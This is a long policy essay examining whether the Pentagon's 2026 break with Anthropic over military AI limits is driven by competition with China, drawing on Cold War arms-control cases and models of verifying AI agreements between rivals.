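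The timing also fits a dispute over contract terms. Michael took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and began reading the contracts signed under Biden. He later said he had a "holy cow" moment when he found dozens of restrictions on models the military used in some of its most sensitive work (Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China*). Pentagon officials say Anthropic's restrictions originally ran to 25 pages.

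Rivalry with China still mattered because it created much of the hurry to adopt AI. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) links Hegseth's demand for unrestricted access to his wish to adopt AI faster than adversaries like China. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) says the department believes it needs the best models without guardrails to stay ahead.

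### A mechanism or an excuse

Believing that China lacks limits on military AI has not usually led US officials to drop their own, as it should have if that belief were the reason for dropping them. The National Interest's *Can Chinese and Russian Drones Attack Without Human Approval?* quotes Nand Mulchandani, who was running the Pentagon's AI centre in 2020, as saying that year that China and Russia were exporting autonomous combat systems with no evidence of adequate safeguards. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI that same year. In 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin warned about Chinese plans for autonomous weapons in a speech that The National Interest's *Pentagon Announces New "Responsible AI" Strategy* connects with a policy of responsible AI. Both officials thought China had weak limits, but neither concluded that the United States should give up its own.

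Washington kept its limit on autonomous systems in nuclear launch decisions without waiting for China. According to The Washington Times (2024), a White House official repeated in June 2024 that such systems should not get near a decision to launch nuclear weapons, although Beijing had not yet agreed to a similar commitment.

The Trump administration has also been inconsistent. In May 2026 it dropped a draft order that would have required safety reviews of new AI models. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to endanger that lead, according to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*. This is the best example of the mechanism, because the president abandoned a specific safeguard and cited China as the reason. But the order would have covered the whole industry, and by August the government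 was telling leading AI companies that it would review their new models after all.

The change between May and August was that Anthropic's Mythos model had frightened officials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Competition with China had not eased. The article says the administration loosened controls on chip sales to China while aiming its harshest restrictions at an American company. A government guided mainly by fear of the PLA would probably have done the reverse, especially as Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA had requested Nvidia and AMD chips.

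Some people also cited China as a reason to keep Anthropic. A former senior official told reporters that shutting down the National Security Agency's use of Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, warned that the military could lose some of the advantage it had gained from using AI in combat because of the dispute. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment thought comparable models could replace Claude without much long-term harm, and called the clash "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". An unnamed person familiar with the military's AI work said Republicans were looking for a way to get rid of Anthropic.

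Half of what the Pentagon demanded concerned Anthropic's refusal to support mass surveillance of Americans, and competition with China can't explain that half either. China uses AI against its own citizens, but the United States doesn't fall behind militarily by declining to do the same.

Competition with China looks mostly like a justification for the break with Anthropic. The rivalry made officials impatient, but a dispute about authority, intensified by politics, seems to have decided how they treated the company. Officials can still sincerely believe the justification, and many people at the Pentagon do fear falling behind.

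Memorandum 11's claim that competitors care little about human oversight can also shape later decisions, whatever its origin. Any official who wants to restore an American limit now has to argue against it. Chinese officials can read it too, and if China has kept some limits, they learn that Washington gives it no credit for them, which makes the limits slightly less worth keeping. Each government's loosening could then encourage the other's, even if neither began by copying the other.

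### Do limits handicap democracies?

Hsieh Pei-Shiue, a Taiwanese defence researcher, offers a more serious version of the Pentagon's worry. Hsieh thinks ethical limits meant for both sides will in practice bind only the democracy, which will then fight at a disadvantage, and cites a missile treaty as a precedent. The argument is more forceful coming from a Taiwanese researcher than from a procurement official, because Taiwan would be among the first to suffer if Hsieh were right.

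The argument holds only if the limit puts a military at a disadvantage in battle. Some limits clearly would, since a navy could lose a ship if a person had to approve every shot at an incoming swarm. But Anthropic was willing to support missile defence. Refusing to field autonomous weapons that don't yet work reliably is a small disadvantage, though it will grow as the technology improves.

Hsieh's argument also leaves out the practical reasons for restraint. Helen Toner, who leads CSET, told SecurityWeek that commanders want to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrongly identified targets because they want their missions to succeed. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI choosing targets, but that people must first be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend. Chinese commanders have some of the same interests,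 even without a free press.

Gilad Abiri's essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the wider belief that a country can gain security by giving up safety rules. Abiri argues that any lead gained this way is short-lived, and notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The essay also argues that the dangers from the missing rules last much longer, and that each country's deregulation encourages the other's until both are less safe. In 2026, American officials put their lead over China at about six months, which supports Abiri's point that an advantage fades quickly.

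Abiri's essay is mainly about regulating the AI industry, and it is less convincing about weapons. Six months matters more in a war than in regulation. If China attacked Taiwan during those six months, even a temporary lead could decide the outcome. Abiri also argues that good rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. That may be true of commercial software, but it doesn't address the case of a commander who has 90 seconds to stop a missile.

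Engineers who build nuclear plants or defence systems traditionally work to a risk threshold, the maximum chance of failure that society will tolerate, and must show that a system meets it before anyone uses it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI developers have replaced these thresholds with vaguer tests of their own, and that talk of an arms race has helped them do so. On this account, a country that lowers its standards out of fear for its security would end up with less secure forces.

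A looser threshold could hurt the side that adopts it, because mistaken strikes can kill allies, waste weapons and make unnecessary enemies. US forces used the Maven system in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran. If software misidentified targets at a hypothetical rate of one in 1,000 and nobody caught the errors, that campaign would include 13 mistaken strikes. At one in 100, it would include 130.

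Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI companies deciding for themselves what counts as safe, and they want established public standards to apply to AI as well. Their reply therefore doesn't vindicate Anthropic. They agree with the Pentagon that a company shouldn't set the rules, but disagree with it over whether the state's own standard is strict enough.

Hsieh's argument still holds for limits that would make a democracy lose a battle and that its enemy wouldn't follow. It doesn't justify dropping limits in general, or dropping those that mainly stop an army from harming itself.

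### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The timing of a rival's decisions is easy to establish but can mislead about their cause. China's new Five-Year Plan came out in March 2026, within weeks of the action against Anthropic, and Table.Media's *AI arms race* (2026) predicted that the plan would speed up military AI. But the party's Central Committee had approved its proposals for the plan the previous October. A rise in Chinese spending on autonomous weapons after March could therefore come from a decision Beijing made months before Hegseth's ultimatum.

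Researchers could learn more from the timing of purchases by comparing different kinds. Suppose someone repeated the CSET study for 2025 and 2026 and found that notices for autonomous strike drones had risen by 50%. If notices for translation and logistics software had also risen by 50%, the Five-Year Plan would be the more likely cause. If those had stayed level, something specific to strike drones must have changed, although the cause could still be the example of Ukraine. Counting the notices that required an operator to confirm the target would be even more useful, because it would measure a limit rather than the number of drones. The short deadlines would help, because if the PLA changed its mind, its experiments would reflect that within months. But the PLA may publish fewer notices now that foreigners study them.

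Internal documents would be better evidence of motive, and the American ones are more likely to become public. The lawsuits could produce emails or memos showing whether officials discussed China's limits before they decided to punish Anthropic or only afterwards, when they had to explain the decision. A leaked Chinese order that relaxed requirements for human approval would support the domestic or technical explanation if it cited jamming in Ukraine or a shortage of trained operators rather than American policy.

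A third approach is to compare rivals with countries that don't regard the United States as a rival. Human Rights Watch (2023) listed Australia, India, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom, as well as China, Russia and Iran, among the states investing heavily in military AI. If rivals and non-rivals loosen their limits at about the same rate, the probable cause is cheaper and better technology. In an invented example, China relaxes two rules in the two years before February 2026 and six in the two years after, while the average for non-rivals rises from two to five. China's increase is four and theirs is three, so at most one of China's four extra changes needs an explanation specific to rivals.

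UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, designed to attack without a link to an operator. Turkey, an American ally, didn't need American pressure on an AI company to build such a weapon.

Comparing rivals with other countries gives an imperfect answer, because American policy can affect those countries too. Britain or Australia might loosen a rule so that its forces could work with American ones, even without fearing an American attack. India considers China a rival rather than the United States, so it could respond to a Chinese change that was itself a response to Washington. Turkey and Israel are probably the most useful comparison, because they have their own drone industries and their own wars.

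## What happened when earlier rivals kept or dropped limits on weapons?

Chinese files on the decisions of 2026 will stay closed for decades, if they ever open. But historians already have American documents and some Soviet evidence on several Cold War weapons limits, so they can compare what each government believed about the other with what was true.

### The dispute over action and reaction

Scholars have argued since the 1960s about how far rivals' weapons decisions drive each other. In a September 1967 speech in San Francisco, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that a nuclear build-up by either superpower necessarily triggers a reaction by the other. For example, he said, his own department didn't know in 1961 how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, so it planned for a large number and ended up with more than it needed. His argument adds uncertainty about the rival to the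 idea in Richardson's equations.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, disputed McNamara's account in 1974. He compared American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with later Soviet deployments and found that the forecasts had been too low for much of the 1960s. American spending on strategic weapons had also been falling. Neither fact fits a race in which the United States kept overestimating its rival and overbuilding in response. In 1979 Harold Brown, then defense secretary, told Congress that the Soviet Union kept building weapons whether the United States built more or cut back.

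Graham Allison and Frederic Morris argued in 1975 that weapons come largely from the military services and laboratories that want them, and that foreign threats often help to justify a programme that already has supporters. On that view, what a rival does after Washington drops a limit depends mostly on who in the rival's government already wanted to drop its own limit.

### The pause in nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961

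On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower, angry about the timing, went ahead and enlarged the American series in case he decided to stop afterwards. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) reconstructs what followed from declassified American papers. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, and two more just after a pause in testing was due to begin. Eisenhower disregarded those two, and for the next 34 months neither side exploded a nuclear bomb.

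Eisenhower's deputy defense secretary thought a pause would hurt the United States militarily, while his science adviser thought it would preserve the American lead. With his advisers divided on the military effects, Eisenhower gave more weight to the political benefits.

Everyone could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes on a seismograph. American scientists had thought they could identify underground tests down to about 5 kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT). By January 1959, data from the last American tests suggested that the threshold was nearer 20 kilotons, more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

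Washington therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By June 1961, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would allow at most three visits a year. If seismographs recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test, inspectors who picked three tremors at random would have a 3% chance of visiting the right site. Twenty visits would raise the chance to 20%, but Moscow refused such intrusive inspections.

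The Americans had no proof of Soviet cheating. In April 1961 their intelligence agencies judged secret tests unlikely, because exposure would do the Soviet Union too much political damage. A month later Robert Komer, a White House official, argued that what the Soviet Union might gain by testing in secret was a greater danger than what the United States lost by not testing. The United States had meanwhile approved nuclear experiments with yields below a pound of TNT, which came close to violating the intent of the pause, if they did not violate it.

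After a hostile summit in Vienna in June, President Kennedy asked how to end the talks so that Moscow would seem to be at fault. In July McNamara recommended preparing to test. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, and the United States followed two weeks later.

American officials had been looking for a way out since June, so the Soviet test influenced the date and who took the blame more than the decision itself. To an outsider, though, those two weeks would have looked like simple action and reaction.

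McDonnell concludes that nuclear cooperation between great powers is more likely to last when neither side expects the other to gain an advantage, leaders think years ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. In the autumn of 1958 these conditions seemed to hold, or at least nobody could show otherwise, but all three had weakened by mid-1961. The American files contain much less about Soviet motives, and McDonnell finds it puzzling that Moscow proposed the pause when it was behind in the technology.

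In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, which kept the part of their earlier limit on testing that was easiest to check. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons because it made underground tests routine.

### Biological weapons after 1969

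On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that he did so after a government study from May to November, and that he allowed research on defences to continue. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years while American and foreign journalists watched.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet Union's decision to build a much larger biological weapons programme, using genetic engineering, to some time between 1969 and 1971. According to Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Moscow had opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning such weapons, but changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the final wording with Washington. The expansion was already under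 way when the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972. The programme ran for about 20 years, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and had broken the treaty.

Soviet scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the United States had closed its military facilities but moved its biological weapons work to universities and private companies. In August 1972 four Soviet officials visited former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and the health minister complained that the visit was superficial.

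Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known the truth but may not have passed it on. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for weapons they wanted.

American intelligence agencies made the problem worse by feeding Moscow false stories about a secret American programme, even though the United States had given up biological weapons. Some of the stories went through a Soviet general working for the United States. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the Soviet programme, argue that this may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax (Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012)).

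The programme also had strong supporters at home. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leadership, wanted money for genetics, where the country lagged far behind the West. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, faced colleagues who thought biological weapons were useless. Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case for stopping, but they lost the debate.

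The Soviet files remain classified, and Zilinskas relies heavily on scientists who had no access to top-level decisions. It isn't clear whether Soviet leaders believed the United States was cheating or just found the belief convenient. Moscow took advantage of a ban that Washington was keeping. But this probably did little military harm to the United States, because Nixon had given up weapons that his government considered of little use, and the country still had nuclear ones.

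### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for battlefields and ships. The United States would eliminate all its ground-launched ones, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear bombs for aircraft by about two-thirds. Bush phoned the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, before the speech, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed and slightly extended them in January 1992.

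Koch (2018) reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the total American nuclear stockpile, including long-range weapons, fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Sokov and Potter estimate in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the Soviet stock of tactical warheads fell 77%, from almost 22,000 in 1991 to about 5,000 in the early 2000s. Together, the two countries removed at least 25,000 tactical warheads, a deeper reduction than any treaty had achieved.

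They did this without inspections or a binding agreement. Gorbachev had proposed negotiating a treaty with verification, but Washington wasn't ready, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. Moscow never published a starting number, so the figure of 22,000 is an unofficial estimate, and nobody can check Russia's claim that it cut the total by 75%.

The two governments also disagreed about what they had promised when they said they would put some warheads in "central storage". The Americans meant sites far from missile and aircraft bases, while the Russians meant any site run by a particular department of their defence ministry, including some at naval bases. Governments that promise "human control" of military AI could misunderstand each other in the same way.

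The American offer probably made the Soviet cuts faster and deeper, but Moscow already had reasons to make some of them. Both governments feared that someone would seize Soviet warheads as the country fell apart. An armed group in Azerbaijan had already tried, and the Soviet army had begun moving warheads out of most of the republics before Bush announced the offer. Sokov and Potter add that both sides wanted to save money and that Gorbachev hoped to improve his standing with Bush. The case is still the best evidence that one side's restraint can lead to the other's.

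Later presidents made similar offers when relations were worse. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed that both countries cut their long-range warheads by about a third through a joint declaration instead of a new treaty. Moscow refused to discuss lower numbers unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

### The missile treaty that left out China

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under on-site inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

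In 1979, after the Soviet Union had deployed new missiles, NATO decided to accept new American ones in Europe while supporting negotiations, as the Congressional Research Service (2017) recounts. Moscow agreed to the ban only after the American missiles had arrived, so the treaty did not begin with American restraint. This supports the view that a rival accepts limits when it faces the weapons itself, although the change of Soviet leader in 1985 was also important.

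China never joined the treaty. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told senators that about 90% of China's land-based missiles fell within the banned range and that his forces had none (Fox News' *Adm. Harris*). When the first Trump administration left the treaty, the White House said China had more than 1,000 such missiles, as did Iran (PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia*). Hsieh Pei-Shiue, the Taiwanese researcher, had cases like this in mind when he warned that limits bind only the democracy.

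The imbalance was real, but smaller than Harris's answer suggests, because the treaty allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and the United States has many of both. China also hadn't broken a promise. It wanted missiles that could reach Taiwan and American bases in the region, and would very likely have built them even if Washington had been free to do the same. China benefited from the American limit, but little evidence suggests that the limit caused its build-up.

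China's missiles also affected Russia. In *An Emerging China-Russia Axis?*, Vaddi (2019) told a congressional commission that Russian officials had complained since the mid-2000s about missiles in neighbouring countries, especially China, and that one defence minister had called keeping the treaty a mistake. Russia later developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of a violation, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. Vaddi is somewhat suspicious of the Russian complaints, since they were also a useful excuse.

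After the treaty ended, President Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. The US Army took its new Typhon launcher to the Philippines for exercises in 2024. Russia dropped its promise in August 2025, citing American deployments. By then it had used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*).

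In July 2026 Germany agreed to buy American Tomahawk missiles, which the Typhon can fire (Bulleri, 2026, *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA*, "Germany buys Tomahawk cruise missiles in the USA"). The next month, Militarnyi's *Germany Invests €12 Billion in Its Own Cruise and Hypersonic Missiles* (2026) described a German plan to develop more missiles at home. These steps look like the cycle McNamara described, but the war in Ukraine would have given both Russia and Germany reasons to want long-range missiles even if the treaty had survived.

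China's nuclear expansion is harder to connect with the treaty's end. In 2019, when China had fewer than 300 nuclear warheads, Vaddi thought it was unlikely to try to match the American or Russian arsenal. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 by mid-2024. That is still far fewer than either country has, but the growth was much faster than most experts had expected. American missiles of the banned type first reached Asia in 2024, when the expansion was well under way, so their arrival can't have started it, though China may have expected them.

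### When restraint was matched

| Limit | Could the rival check it? | Cost of wrongly trusting the rival | Political relations | Interests inside the rival government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing, 1958 | Yes in the atmosphere, not for small underground tests | Possibly high | Worse by 1961 | Little evidence on the Soviet side | Both kept it for 34 months |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The closures, but not whether work continued elsewhere | Low for Washington | Improving | Scientists and officers wanted a bigger programme | Moscow secretly broke the treaty |
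| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Very little | Fairly low | Unusually good | Leaders wanted warheads under firm control | Moscow made matching cuts |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Yes, through inspections | Moderate | Good, then poor | Chinese and Russian officials wanted the missiles | Russia broke the treaty and China stayed outside |

Verification helped maintain limits on weapons, but it wasn't enough to preserve the INF Treaty, and the 1991 cuts went ahead without verification. Good relations weren't enough either, as Moscow expanded its biological weapons programme while its relations with Washington were improving.

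The United States was most willing to act first when a rival's cheating would do it little harm. Nixon and Bush both gave up weapons that had lost much of their value to the country. Their restraint was therefore a weak signal of good intentions, and we can learn little from either case about limits that would make a country lose a battle.

Interests inside the Soviet government seem to best explain why 1969 and 1991 turned out differently. In 1969 powerful people there wanted a biological weapons programme, and Nixon's decision did not stop them. In 1991 Soviet leaders wanted to bring their warheads under control, and the American offer helped them do it. Historians would need many more than these four well-known cases to estimate how often each condition matters.

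Soviet evidence partly supports both McNamara and his critics. Former Soviet planners interviewed in the early 1990s, whose accounts Zilinskas uses, said that new Soviet weapons were mostly copies of American technology or responses to it. They also said that under Leonid Brezhnev the Politburo, the party's top leadership, largely left decisions about forces to the military, and that personalities mattered as much as institutions. So American weapons strongly influenced what the Soviet Union tried to build, while domestic politics had more influence on how much it built and whether it stopped.

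For military AI, this suggests that Chinese engineers will study what Claude's replacements can do for the Pentagon. The PLA would decide separately whether to stop asking officers to approve targets, and that decision would have its own supporters and opponents.

### From warheads to software

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital, hard to detect, useful for almost everything and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that the comparison can still help, partly by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

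The most obvious difficulty is checking whether rivals comply. Other states can detect a nuclear explosion from the tremors it causes, and inspectors can count missiles as workers destroy them. Rivals have no comparable way to check a drone's settings or whether an army follows a vendor's contract terms.

The closest match is the case of biological weapons. Washington opened its old laboratories to visitors, and the KGB said that the work had moved to private companies. A Chinese official who distrusted an American limit on AI could say the same, with better grounds, because the Pentagon buys from several private companies and one supplier's refusal is weak evidence of what the others provide.

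Software can also change much faster than a warhead stockpile. The United States needed until 2003 to finish its cuts in tactical warheads, and a country that changed its mind would have taken years to rebuild them. Soldiers could take only minutes to turn off the step in which an operator confirms a target. A rival would have almost no warning, which seems a strong reason not to trust anyone's restraint.

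But the rival may be able to change just as quickly. If its own drones can already attack without confirmation, it can keep the confirmation step in peacetime and turn it off once it has evidence that the other side has done so. It loses little by waiting. Waiting is riskier if the first hour of a war could decide the outcome, or if the rival would still need to design the software and train its crews. This approach also requires each side to build a capability it hopes not to use, which could alarm the other.

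A company's limit protects a rival even less than a government's setting does, because the government can replace the company. A company's limit is also much harder to quantify. Washington and Moscow could argue about whether a cut was 64% or 75%, but there is no similar measure of how much restraint is lost when a contract stops ruling out autonomous weapons and instead defers to Pentagon policy.

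Of the lessons from these earlier cases, the role of domestic interests applies most readily to AI. Chinese drone makers and military institutes want money, as Ovchinnikov did, and can point to Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic as proof that the Americans are abandoning restraint. That makes their case easier to argue, but if Hegseth had left the company alone, they could still have argued that its refusal was a trick or that other companies were doing the work.

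### Governments that punished their own experts and companies

In each of the four cases, the American president made a decision about his own country's weapons. None involved a government penalising a private supplier, so the Cold War comparison would leave out the pressure on Anthropic even if it were otherwise perfect.

J. Robert Oppenheimer's case is closer in one respect, because other scientists could see that they too might be punished for disagreeing, as AI companies can now. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the US government against a rushed programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered the work to continue. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, after charges that included his opposition to the bomb and his past links with communists. His punishment can't have led Moscow to start its own programme,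 because the Soviet Union had tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953, ten months before the commission's decision. Truman's order to build the bomb was also far more relevant to Soviet planners than the treatment of one adviser.

The Justice Department's dispute with Apple is a closer comparison for a dispute over software. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write a program that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case in March after finding another way in. China was already citing Western practice before the court ruled. In December 2015 it passed a law requiring technology companies to help the authorities decrypt data, and a Chinese official defended the law as much the same as what other major countries did. A Chinese official might one day use the Anthropic dispute in a similar way, though a locked phone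 poses no military threat to China.

Google's pledge on weapons tests the opposite possibility, that a rival will copy a company's restraint if Washington tolerates it. In 2018, after employee protests, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers and didn't blacklist Google, which kept the promise in its published principles until February 2025. In 2023 and 2024, while the pledge was in force, the PLA issued the 9,000 AI procurement notices that CSET studied. It might have bought even more without the pledge, but other American companies were selling AI to the Pentagon then, so Chinese planners had little reason to see one company's promise as American restraint.

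## Can agreements between rivals keep the limits in place?

An agreement between governments could avoid the weakness of Google's pledge by binding the armed forces, whoever supplies their software. China and the United States could then each keep a limit regardless of what the other's AI companies, such as Anthropic or DeepSeek, refuse to do. But each government would need a way to detect violations by the other, and enough time to respond.

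### What inspectors would have to see

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that inspection is the reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to be confident that a state is complying, but as Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, that much transparency can threaten the state's security by helping the other side attack.

Inspectors' access can be pictured as a scale from 0, where they see nothing, to 10, where they see everything. If a rival needs level 6 before it trusts the agreement, and the inspected army becomes vulnerable at level 8, the two can settle on 7. If the army becomes vulnerable at level 4, no level of access is both convincing and safe, so the agreement fails even if both governments want it.

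Limits on missiles in hardened silos were fairly easy to verify, since inspectors could count the missiles without learning how to destroy them all at once. Limits on military AI are harder to verify without exposing military secrets. To confirm that a drone waits for an operator's approval, an inspector would want to read its software, examine its link to the operator and look at records of past strikes. From the software, the inspector could learn how the drone recognises a tank, and therefore how to hide one or build a decoy. The inspector could also learn what to jam from the link and how the army fights from the records.

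Engineers could design drones so that inspections reveal less. If a drone's firing circuit closed only on a signal from the operator, inspectors could test the circuit without reading the code that recognises targets. If one drone in ten lacked the circuit, a random check of 20 would find at least one of those drones about 88% of the time. But the army could remove the circuits after the inspectors left, and it probably wouldn't allow visits in wartime, when the limit matters most.

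Nuclear command is the most dangerous system to open to inspection, but a government has strong reasons of its own to keep a human in charge of it, so its rival needs less proof that it is doing so. The two sides would still have to decide what the limit covers. An article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and urges both countries to look for red lines they can accept. The two countries might, for example, allow AI to sort radar data but not to recommend a launch.

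### Why a verified agreement might not last

Gan's model shows how an agreement that both sides can check may still weaken over time. It concerns a pause in developing the most capable AI, not a rule about weapons. A leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI models, so the gap between the models stays the same, but each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would start from the same AI model with more computing power. The leader would therefore have less time to discover the cheating and respond.

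In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival does respond in time, the race resumes and the country that cheated gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the rival has a 32% chance of discovering it and responding in time, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A low chance of discovery can therefore deter cheating, but at 32%, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

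As the time to respond shrinks, it takes more monitoring to keep the chance at 32%. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is what it gains from a joint pause over a race. At the prices Gan assumes, monitoring becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
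|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart its own work | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

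Gan chose the payoffs and prices for illustration, so the table can show what shortens or lengthens an agreement but can't forecast how long a real one would last. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. If exposure to inspectors harmed each country as much as using those resources did, the effective price would double, and on these numbers the agreement would never start.

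Computing power matters less for human control of weapons, because an army that already has suitable drones could switch off the human approval step in minutes. The danger depends more on how many such drones the army has. An army with 50 would gain little by breaking the agreement, but with 50,000 the first day's advantage might decide a battle. It would therefore be easier for governments to agree on a limit before they buy many of these drones, and American pressure on AI companies could shorten that period if it speeds up the buying.

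### Multilateral talks before and after the American reversal

Governments have discussed military AI at the UN and at a series of summits whose texts are not legally binding. The American position changed after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

| Occasion | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed the text | Endorsed it | Did not endorse it |
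| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, late 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed the text | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse the text | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |
| Treaty talks in Geneva, November 2026 | Helped to weaken the text | Reportedly willing to accept a protocol | Refused the word "negotiate" |

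The United States moved the furthest. But its vote against the 2025 resolution and its refusal of the A Coruña text both came before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, so the pressure on the company can't have caused either decision. A more probable explanation is that the administration disliked both international rules and company rules.

China doesn't appear to have been following Washington, because its hesitation began before the American reversal. It declined to endorse the Seoul text when Biden's government endorsed it, and it abstained in both 2023 and 2025, while the American vote changed from yes to no.

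The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. Supporters could write one elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, but the United States, China and Russia stayed out of that treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons without those three would do little to reassure any of them.

Larger meetings on AI have mostly avoided weapons. In July 2026 all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Secretary-General António Guterres called again for controls on autonomous weapons, but none of the meeting's four themes was military. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

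### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted from its subject, military use, into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing risks.

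Six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy wise, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement therefore needed no inspectors, so it is a poor model for limits that a government would keep only if its rival did.

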